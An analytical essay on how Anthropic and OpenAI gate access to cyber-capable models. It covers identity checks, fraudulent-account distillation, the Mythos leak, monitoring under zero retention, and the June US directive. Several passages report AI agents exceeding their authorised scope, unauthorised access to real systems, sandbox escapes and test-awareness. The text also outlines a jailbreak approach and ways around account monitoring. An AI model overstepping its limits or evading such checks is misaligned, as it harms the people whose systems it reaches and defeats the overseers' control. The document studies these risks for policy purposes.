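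Such controls should work well when an AI agent strays from its assigned target, a real danger as the Hugging Face break-in showed. They help less when the customer lies about the target. If a user claims permission to test a hospital's network, the monitoring system can check whether the agent stays inside that network, but verifying the claim requires independent evidence that the hospital agreed. Anthropic has the same problem. In-house red teams confirm that they have a process for authorising tests, but the published requirements don't make them send Anthropic the authorisation for each one.

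The programmes compare as follows.

| Tier | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What it monitors or still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Identity, business details, description of work, account security | Defensive work with fewer blocks | Retained data, with human review of warnings by default; most multistage attacks |
| Anthropic Red Team | Also professional evidence, team, staff background checks, devices and network | Penetration testing and exploit writing | Same monitoring; ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems |
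| Anthropic Specialized | Also authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Tests of critical systems, with the fewest blocks | Same monitoring; activities banned in every tier |
| OpenAI Blue | Identity and a hardware key for individuals; an organisational review for enterprises | Fewer refusals on some general models | Monitoring for abuse; most advanced offensive requests |
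| OpenAI Red | Separate approval with stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on newer general models | Monitoring for abuse; some filters and refusals remain |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Further approval, verified security set-up, network address | GPT-6 Cyber | More frequent check-ins on high-risk requests; work outside the agreed scope |

Of the five facts a developer might want to know about a user, both programmes are best at establishing that the account holder is a particular person. The photo ID links the account to a name, and the login requirements help stop other people from using it. Certificates, CVE credits and accreditations are evidence of a role. A client's statement of work shows that somebody authorised a past task, but not that anybody has authorised the current one. To assess intent, Anthropic relies on employers' background checks in its upper tiers, and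 OpenAI asks for legal attestations, which don't detect false statements but do leave a record of them.

### An independent bug hunter applies to both

Suppose a woman makes her living finding and reporting browser flaws for rewards. She works alone, has a passport and has a public record of 30 accepted reports. She wants a model to help her check whether a suspected flaw is real and then write an exploit, because some companies pay more for a working demonstration.

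She starts with Anthropic and buys a Pro plan, since the free plan doesn't qualify. In the portal she chooses to verify as an individual, shows her passport and takes a selfie if Anthropic asks for one. She describes her work, checks that strangers can open her public profile on a bug bounty site, and links to it. If all goes well, Defense Access turns on automatically about two days later. It covers her bounty research as internal use, and she can use it to validate the flaw.

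Exploit writing falls under Red Team Access, which doesn't accept individuals. She could register a company, but the route for small firms requires two certified testers and a year in business. Her best chance may be to publish her next finding under the company's name, because a recent CVE credit in that name would meet the evidence requirement for an established testing firm. She would still need the right kind of account and all the security controls, including a background check on herself as the company's only employee.

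Individual applicants to OpenAI complete most of the steps before the identity check. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security. They register two secure ways of signing in, one of them a FIDO2 physical security key, and OpenAI then disables their password and login codes sent by email or text message. Applicants who lose both their keys and their recovery codes may lose the account permanently. They then verify their identity, register the key for Daybreak and check whether OpenAI has approved them.

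With Blue, she can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from GPT-6.2 Sol, and she can't apply for Red. Her access is much the same with both companies. She can use a lower tier that helps her confirm flaws, but can't enter the higher tier for exploit writing on her own. Neither company has to investigate her authorisation closely, because a bounty programme's public rules already give permission to anyone who follows them. Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle check her target against those rules, which would be much easier than checking a private contract.

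If Anthropic refused her, she could reapply after a week with better evidence. But in August, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff could not overturn or explain the result. If OpenAI still works this way, a legitimate researcher whom it wrongly rejects has little chance of correcting the mistake.

### How often the checks go wrong

Neither company gives error rates in its published programme rules. Even a low rate could matter, because OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA.

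OpenAI has acknowledged one failure in its verification process, a technical fault that it found and corrected in August. It then removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and invited some users to reapply under the current requirements. OpenAI didn't say how many accounts the fault affected or whether anyone had misused them. The episode does show that the company can withdraw access from a group of users after admitting them.

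Some error rates would be fairly easy to publish. A company knows how many applicants it refuses and how many of those it later accepts on better evidence, which gives a rough minimum for wrongful refusals. It also knows how many members it removes for misuse. The share of malicious applicants who are admitted is much harder to estimate, because those who succeed try to hide their intentions. But either company could hire testers to apply with invented firms and forged certificates, and count how many were admitted.

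## How identity gates fail

A developer can check every applicant correctly and still lose control of who uses the model. An identity gate also depends on approved users keeping their access to themselves and continuing to behave well, on suppliers that handle the model keeping outsiders away from it, and on the developer noticing when any of this goes wrong. The evidence from 2026 includes a great deal about fake accounts, one well-known leak of a restricted model, and very little about vetted users who turned to crime.

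### Fake accounts by the thousand

Distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers, gives the best measure of how easily people get past account checks. Distillers want millions of answers, so they need many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access anyway. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network, which resells access through accounts it controls, ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

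Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two US senators in June. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed, so most of the accounts would have looked ordinary to anyone examining them one at a time. In the February cases, Anthropic found the campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skill.

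These accusations come from a competitor. The three laboratories had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately respond either. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around OpenAI's restrictions. This supports the general picture, although OpenAI is a rival too.

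Most of these were probably ordinary accounts, which are far easier to open than assembling the evidence for Anthropic's Red Team tier would be, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an impostor could reach the upper tiers. But impostors were already using a route meant for defenders months before the present tiers existed. Anthropic listed security research programmes, along with educational and start-up accounts, among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

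### Access that changes hands

A real person can pass an identity check and then let somebody else use the account. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarises an investigation by the think tank ChinaTalk, describes a trade with separate businesses for opening accounts, supplying phone numbers, creating false credentials and relaying requests. Parts of the trade exploit people who provide their biometric data, so the person whose selfie matched the passport may never use the account.

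ChinaTalk reports that buyers can get Claude for as little as 10% of the usual price, though this figure is only a rough guide because it rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. If it is roughly right, passing identity checks costs so little that resellers can undercut the company they buy from. Stolen credit cards, free credits and shared subscriptions also help explain the discount. Some sellers also cheat their customers by substituting a worse model. In a test by the German research centre CISPA, a model that a proxy sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, against 83.82% for the model Google supplied directly.

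Thieves can also take access from an honest customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists, suspected of ties to the criminal group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. If keys had expired after seven days, as they do in Anthropic's cyber programme, this would have shortened the thieves' access, unless they could return to the supplier and steal the next key.

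The customer in that case could have lost the key even if its own security had been excellent. Suppliers are attractive targets because they hold access to many customers. After breaching another software provider, members of the same collective gathered more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

### The Mythos Preview leak

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

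Bloomberg based its account on documentation and a person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The unauthorized users belonged to a private online forum and had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the forum gathers information about unreleased models. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly said they were motivated by curiosity. An employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026).

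Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut off the group's access, or whether the group had used the model's offensive abilities. The vendor's name was also unclear, according to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

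Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so the claim that nobody used the model for hacking still depends on Bloomberg's reporting, and probably on what the group told Bloomberg.

The access came through a supplier, and no one has shown that Anthropic chose the wrong partners. AI companies commonly use contractors for work such as testing models, so people who never applied to a trusted access programme may still be able to leak a model.

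David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Simple arithmetic supports this. If 5,000 people have access and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. With 50 people it is about 5%. The number of organisations in a programme can therefore be a very misleading guide to how closely a developer holds the model. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached Mythos, but that is a guess. The forum's success shows that outsiders could get in, but it doesn't show that anyone else did.

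The absence of reported cyber use is reassuring about the damage but not about detection, because a filter that looks for hacking would not flag an intruder who asks for something harmless. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, so it may have learned of the access from journalists. If so, a patient attacker could have had the same two weeks with the model, out of a head start of about four months.

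### Vetted users who turn to harm

There is no well-documented case from 2026 of a member of a trusted access programme using it for crime. The nearest evidence is from Anthropic's September report, where one of the extortionists claimed that two of the companies they had broken into and extorted had also paid them legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws. Nothing suggests that this person had verified access to Claude. But an independent researcher applying for access would offer this kind of record, and a reviewer who checked it would find that it was real.

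An identity gate around the strongest model does not stop attackers from using the next strongest. In its report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it credits the models' safeguards. But Anthropic can report only what it detects, and criminals may have had little need for the restricted models. The attackers in the report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are more widely available. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products recognised it.

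### When the developer has no records to search

Under zero data retention, a developer's automated systems can examine each prompt and answer, but they then discard both. These checks may catch an openly dangerous request, but probably not a project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that monitoring has to compare activity across sessions and accounts, so somebody must store the data for a while. Stolen credentials are also hard to spot without a record of how the customer normally behaves.

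Cloud resale also leaves the developer with incomplete records. The networks of fraudulent accounts spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds, which makes it harder for any one company to see the whole pattern. Resale can happen without the developer's agreement. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that some questions put to Moonshot's Kimi models went to Claude instead. One was an inquiry about surveillance cameras with links to China's army.

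In June, Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days. The policy also covered customers with zero data retention who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, according to Anthropic's support pages. Many regulated companies found this difficult because strict rules govern who may see legal papers, drug-safety reports and similar material.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's proposed remedy. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of that activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic plans equivalent controls for customers of the three big cloud platforms.

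OpenAI began testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August. The main difference is that OpenAI itself receives the warning, which the company describes as a narrowly defined safety signal that doesn't include the underlying prompts or answers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

Sending warnings to the customer should work well against a thief with a stolen login or an employee who breaks the rules. The customer's security team knows who is on holiday and which tests it has scheduled, so it can judge an alert better than Anthropic could. But in a trusted access programme for cybersecurity, the admitted users often are the security team, so a warning about misuse may go to the people responsible for it. OpenAI's design is better there, provided the signal contains enough information for OpenAI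 to act on.

Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's system was still in private beta, with customers including Salesforce and Stripe, when the company released Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that until the system is ready, the exception for members who already have zero data retention also covers that model. As a result, some users with access to unusually strong tools leave very few records.

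### What the remedies cost

Each failure has a fairly obvious remedy, but somebody has to pay for it.

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor gets an account | Stronger proof of identity and role | Less privacy, more wrongful refusals, applicants who give up |
| A member lends, sells or loses access | Short-lived keys, secure logins, alerts for unusual use | Administrative work, and lockouts of honest users |
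| A supplier exposes the model | The same checks for contractors, and fewer of them | Slower testing and less outside help |
| A vetted user turns to harm | Monitoring, staff background checks, quick withdrawal of access | Reviewers' time, and interruptions to legitimate work that looks suspicious |
| The developer lacks records | Automated checks on records in the customer's storage | Storage fees, staff to handle alerts, less direct oversight by the developer |

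Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud provider for it. They also need staff to investigate the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has such staff, but a small security firm may have to take people off the defensive work it wanted the model for.

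Identity checks have less visible drawbacks. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the consultancy Forrester expects frustrated users to leave and Anthropic to struggle to show that its appeals are fair and that it protects people's privacy. Forrester also expects the checks to deter some hackers.

A developer can instead make each account less useful to an impostor. Distillers most want a model's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers, so Anthropic restricted how reasoning can move between accounts and added a filter that blocks attempts to extract it. It also caps persistent abusers' usage and bills them for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presents the resulting 90% to 99% fall in harvested data as early evidence. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in an internal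 test, automated attackers recovered protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, but in only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards.

Both results come from the companies themselves and concern copying a model rather than using it to hack. Still, these measures work even if the developer doesn't recognise that an account holder is an impostor.

They also have drawbacks. Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue. It says the filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate is per request, the filter could still wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also warns that developers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation.

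### An honest user with a straying agent

All these remedies try to limit the model to trustworthy users, but checking a user's identity doesn't show what the model will do. This mattered less when models only answered questions, because a person had to act on the answer. An AI agent can run commands, use passwords it finds and connect to other computers, so it can break into a system that its user never meant to access.

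The UK AI Security Institute is about as well vetted as a user can be, yet its agents went outside the intended boundary during a test that OpenAI describes. The institute told the agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. It also gave them internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the models' cyber filters. The review identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

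Newer models seem to go beyond their set limits less often. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted area for running programs, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported. However, suspicion of being in a test also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

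Verifying a user's identity doesn't stop an agent from going beyond its instructions, even if those instructions were clear and the user had every permission they needed. The developer will know whom to contact when that happens, but to prevent the damage, the user would have to limit what the agent can reach, for example by disconnecting the test network from the internet. The agent then can't download new tools, which makes it a less realistic attacker and a less useful tester.

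## Who is left out and who decides

Even a user verification system that made no mistakes would give its operator the power to choose which defenders get the best tools. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held most of that power, and for 18 days in June the US Department of Commerce took over Anthropic's share. Delaying a release, by contrast, withholds the model from all outsiders, so no security firm can complain that the developer favoured a competitor.

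Delaying release for everyone is more equal than admitting only some users, but the people excluded may still prefer selective access. For example, a small hospital may be excluded while the makers of its operating system and browser are admitted. Their fixes then protect the hospital too, so it is safer than if nobody had the model. If the admitted organisations mostly secure their own private networks instead, the hospital gains nothing. It may even become less safe, because attackers who find big banks harder to break into can turn to hospitals, and published fixes can point attackers to flaws in machines the hospital hasn't updated. The objection to selective access is therefore weaker when the developer admits maintainers of shared software than when it admits companies that mainly protect themselves.

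When a developer delays release, it still decides when the wait ends, and its own staff can use the model throughout. But everyone can see that one decision, whereas whoever verifies users makes thousands of decisions that few people besides the applicants hear about.

### Lobbying for a place

By June, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Lobbying favours firms that already have connections. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's early partners included Amazon Web Services and Apple.

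Companies that join early keep an advantage. When Anthropic merged its programmes in October, it moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier, without requiring new approval for current models. New applicants to that tier face an in-depth review with no target date. Membership is also good advertising. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had accepted ArmorCode, a security company. Customers may read such news as a judgement on a firm's products, although Anthropic mainly checks who the firm is and what work it does.

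Firms outside the United States often waited longer. OpenAI offered the European Union access to GPT-5.5-Cyber when Anthropic had not yet offered anything comparable. Project Glasswing at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide and should be included. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's June expansion to more than 15 countries reached India, though Anthropic didn't name the recipients. In November, Data Ingenious, an email company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2.

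Nasscom's argument was good by Anthropic's own standard, since Anthropic chose partners partly by how many people an attack on them would affect. The Indian firms that got access waited about two months for it, roughly half the head start that defenders probably had.

Anthropic's published grounds for refusal help explain who may wait longest. In October Anthropic said it might turn down an organisation whose main business isn't defence or whose identity it can't confirm. It also considers the laws where the organisation operates and the risk that capabilities leak or that somebody forces the organisation to share its access. It is even more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

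Rejecting a firm because its government could compel it makes sense as a security measure, since even an honest firm may be unable to refuse. But the firm can't overcome that objection by sending better evidence. The published grounds for rejection name no countries, so a company in Hanoi or Istanbul can't tell in advance whether applying is worth the effort.

### Researchers in the lower tier

Independent researchers can join both programmes, but mostly only at the lower level. Some complain that the limits on OpenAI's Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA.

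OpenAI's own numbers support them, since Blue hardly raised the share of sensitive requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Blue as access to that model without its system-level cyber guardrails. If so, most of the remaining refusals probably come from the model's training, which is the same for every user. OpenAI has responded to a similar complaint at the next access tier up. GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing researchers and completed 57.3% of sensitive requests, and OpenAI says its successor completes 95.0%. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that it could not verify these figures.

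The complaint is slightly overstated, because researchers can run the same open-weight models as attackers, as Hugging Face's staff did in July. Lawfare reports that people who look for vulnerabilities are getting better at using such models. That makes the two sides roughly equal, but a head start is meant to put defenders ahead, and Blue gives very little of that advantage to researchers who need to write exploits.

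### The companies' replies

OpenAI answers the charge of favouritism with the objective, automated criteria it proposed in April. In a later action plan, it rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations. It argues that defenders need wide access because attackers already use AI for phishing, reconnaissance and malware. TechInformed reports that OpenAI wants to reach more defenders through intermediaries, including industry bodies and companies that manage security for others.

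Objective criteria reduce favouritism. An automated passport check should give the same result for an Apple engineer and a hobbyist. But software can check a passport much more easily than it can check whether someone deserves to be trusted with an exploit-writing model, so the upper tiers still depend on human judgement. When OpenAI announced its April expansion, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noticed that anyone could verify with a government ID but the best tools required a further application form. He thought this was not particularly different from Project Glasswing. Somebody also has to choose the criteria, and an objective requirement such as a professional certificate still shuts out people who taught themselves.

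OpenAI tries to reach small organisations mostly through subsidies and outside vendors. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, and invites local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register. Firms such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build the models into their own products and services. A hospital can then benefit without applying to OpenAI or employing an exploit specialist, but it has to buy from a vendor OpenAI picked, which strengthens large vendors.

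Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was deliberately conservative when it launched Fable 5, a public version of its strongest model. She said the filters would catch some legitimate security work.

Both companies also make money from selective access, which lets them sell models that they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Axios pointed out that both were considering going public. A refused applicant is a lost customer, so a company short of revenue might admit too many people. The conflict of interest is sharper over competing products. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, and also decides which security firms may offer products built on its less restricted models. It may have good safety reasons to turn a product down, but a rejected competitor would find it hard to tell those from commercial ones.

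The companies lose their power over a capability once a good open-weight equivalent appears. But each stronger model gives them power over new capabilities, so firms that depend on access always have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### The directive of 12 June

In June the US government showed that it could overrule a developer's choice of users altogether. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that pass some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. Only Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, which is the same model without some of those safeguards.

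On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone to make sure it complied. Its other models stayed available. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that it is hard to sort users by nationality because companies build models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it.

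Lutnick cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but didn't explain why these two models needed the restriction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. The method was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

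Testers had attacked Anthropic's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, but the company expected that somebody eventually would. It objected that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look harmless, so outsiders can't reliably judge how serious it was.

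The department explained so little that people also could not tell whether other motives played a part, including any connected to Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute arose because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that President Trump had told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, which had sued twice, alleging illegal retaliation.

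The order also affected defenders. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, one critic said a blunt restriction could slow patching, split teams of mixed nationality and push people toward less transparent workarounds. GovCon Wire reported that parts of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, also lost Mythos 5. If the head start was about four months, 18 days is about 15% of it, though defenders could still use older models.

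### From a nationality test to a list

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. An unnamed source in The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) said there were more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies. Fortune (2026) counted about 200 firms with access to Mythos earlier that month, so perhaps half of them were still waiting.

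According to the letter, the department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger of the model ending up in the wrong hands) and found the safeguards appropriate. The letter did not make clear how anyone had dealt with Amazon's concern. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that "no one knows how these companies are picked".

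The department was letting selected organisations use the version with fewer safeguards while still keeping Fable 5, the better protected version, from the public. This seemingly backwards decision makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted Anthropic's filters.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked closely "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

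The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly about chip exports to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that the regulation cited in June concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

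The essay also argues that using a hosted model probably isn't an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, but someone who uses Fable sees its answers, not its weights or source code. The government could reply that users can extract the model's abilities from those answers through distillation. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later without settling the question.

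### A developer's gate and a national one

The first letter replaced Anthropic's judgement of organisations with a test of nationality. Under that test, an American convicted of fraud was acceptable but a British engineer who defended an American hospital was not. Nationality may be some evidence of whether a foreign government can pressure a person, so the test was loosely connected to espionage, but it had almost no connection to crime. Under the second letter, access again depended on a judgement of organisations, much as it did in Project Glasswing, but the government now chose them.

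There are decent arguments for giving the state this job. It may know from intelligence work which firms an adversary has penetrated, it doesn't earn money from subscriptions, and voters can eventually remove the people in charge. But in June the department used its authority without publishing criteria, so the public had little basis for holding anyone to account.

OpenAI was also affected. It delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also picks customers, but a firm it turns down can try Anthropic, whereas a government can block access to both companies' models.

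The US government still helps to review every application for Specialized Access in Anthropic's programme. This is easier to defend than the June directive, because the tier covers attacks on power grids and bank networks, and a government is well placed to confirm who has permission to test them. But the published rules don't specify how Anthropic and the government share the decision, or what happens if they disagree. A foreign grid operator may be reluctant to apply, because it must describe the offensive tests it wants to run, and that could show American officials where it thinks its grid is weak. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

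### What users give up in privacy

People waiting for a staged release give up no privacy, but individuals seeking verified access must provide a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and the programmes then monitor what they do. When OpenAI's scheme began, a company called Persona processed the identity documents, so applicants had to trust a second business with them.

Leaked face scans pose a lasting risk because people can't change their face the way they can change a password. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms because criminals or governments dislike what they publish, and for them showing a passport may be a bigger obstacle than any test of skill. The risk grows when a developer holds both the identity documents and the usage logs, because someone who stole both would learn which named researcher was working on which unfixed flaw.

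Checking identity mostly lets the developer trace people after something goes wrong. That may justify requiring a passport for exploit writing. It is a weaker reason to require one from someone who only wants to confirm a flaw in their own project. In that case, the developer could instead accept proof that the person controls the project, perhaps with a personhood credential.

A less obvious drawback of verifying users is that it could make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners by order. In June, Anthropic shut everyone out partly because it is so hard to sort users by nationality. A developer that collects passports has some of the information it would need to enforce such an order against foreigners alone. American users would benefit by keeping their access, but the government would probably face much less resistance at home because its own citizens would not lose the model.

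### What would make a gate fair

Whoever decides who gets access will always refuse some honest people. Their decisions are easier to accept if they publish their rules, explain each refusal, let applicants appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and answer to an oversight body that neither sells access nor chooses the users. The two programmes and the June controls compare as follows.

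| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Commerce Department in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Detailed evidence lists and general grounds for refusal | Clear steps for individuals, broad criteria for organisations | No published criteria for its list |
| Reasons for refusal | No promise of individual reasons | No explanation of failed identity checks, as of August | No specific security concern in the first letter |
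| Appeal | A new application after seven days | None after a failed identity check, as of August | A licence application or a lawsuit |
| Independent oversight | None in the published rules | None in the published rules | No review by other agencies; questions in Congress afterwards |

Anthropic does best on rules, although it keeps wide discretion. It also lets members challenge individual blocks. Fintable (2026) published a September letter in which Anthropic's safeguards team invites a member to report wrongly blocked requests through a form and promises to review the specific block. This helps people who already have access, but an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can only apply again, possibly without knowing what to change.

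Companies have reason to be vague about why they reject an applicant, because a full explanation would show impostors which forgery failed. But they could name the type of problem without giving the details. A message such as "We couldn't confirm your employer" would let an honest applicant send a better document while revealing fairly little to a forger.

Oversight is the biggest gap. Government officials help choose the members of Specialized Access, so they can't also be an independent check on those choices. The neutral board that the 2021 survey of large models proposed for staged releases would come closer to independent oversight. A cheaper first step would be to let an outside auditor examine a sample of refusals and publish acceptance rates by country and size of organisation. Nasscom could then cite figures instead of relying on letters, and Anthropic could show that small and foreign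 applicants are refused for good reasons, if that is true.

Appeals also have to be fast. If defenders have about four months before attackers catch up, a researcher who wins an appeal after three months has lost most of the benefit of access. A few days would be reasonable for Defense Access, where Anthropic already aims to decide on applications within two days.

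## Biology compared with cybersecurity

A head start helps defenders in cybersecurity because they can repair software within months. Biology is the other field in which developers restrict their strongest models, but its defences take years to build and a single attack could do far more harm. An access policy that works for cyber tools may therefore be wrong for biology.

### Defences that take years

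A software patch costs almost nothing to copy and often installs automatically. Defences against disease include vaccines, treatments, early outbreak detection and stockpiles of protective equipment, most of which people have to manufacture, store and deliver. In the United States, a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to approval, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

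An emergency can shorten this a lot. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but it took most of another year to get a first dose to half the world's population. Scientists also knew which virus they were fighting. During a head start, defenders wouldn't know which disease an attacker might choose, so they would have to improve defences that work against many diseases.

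The earlier formula for exposure gives a rough idea of the difference. If every defender has access, with a six-month head start, one month of searching, and repairs that halve the remaining weaknesses every two months, 18% of the exposure is left. If halving the weaknesses takes five years instead, 94% is left, and reaching 18% would take twelve and a half years of repairs. The five-year figure is invented, but even halving them every two years would leave 87%. The calculation also treats diseases as a list of bugs to work through, which they aren't.

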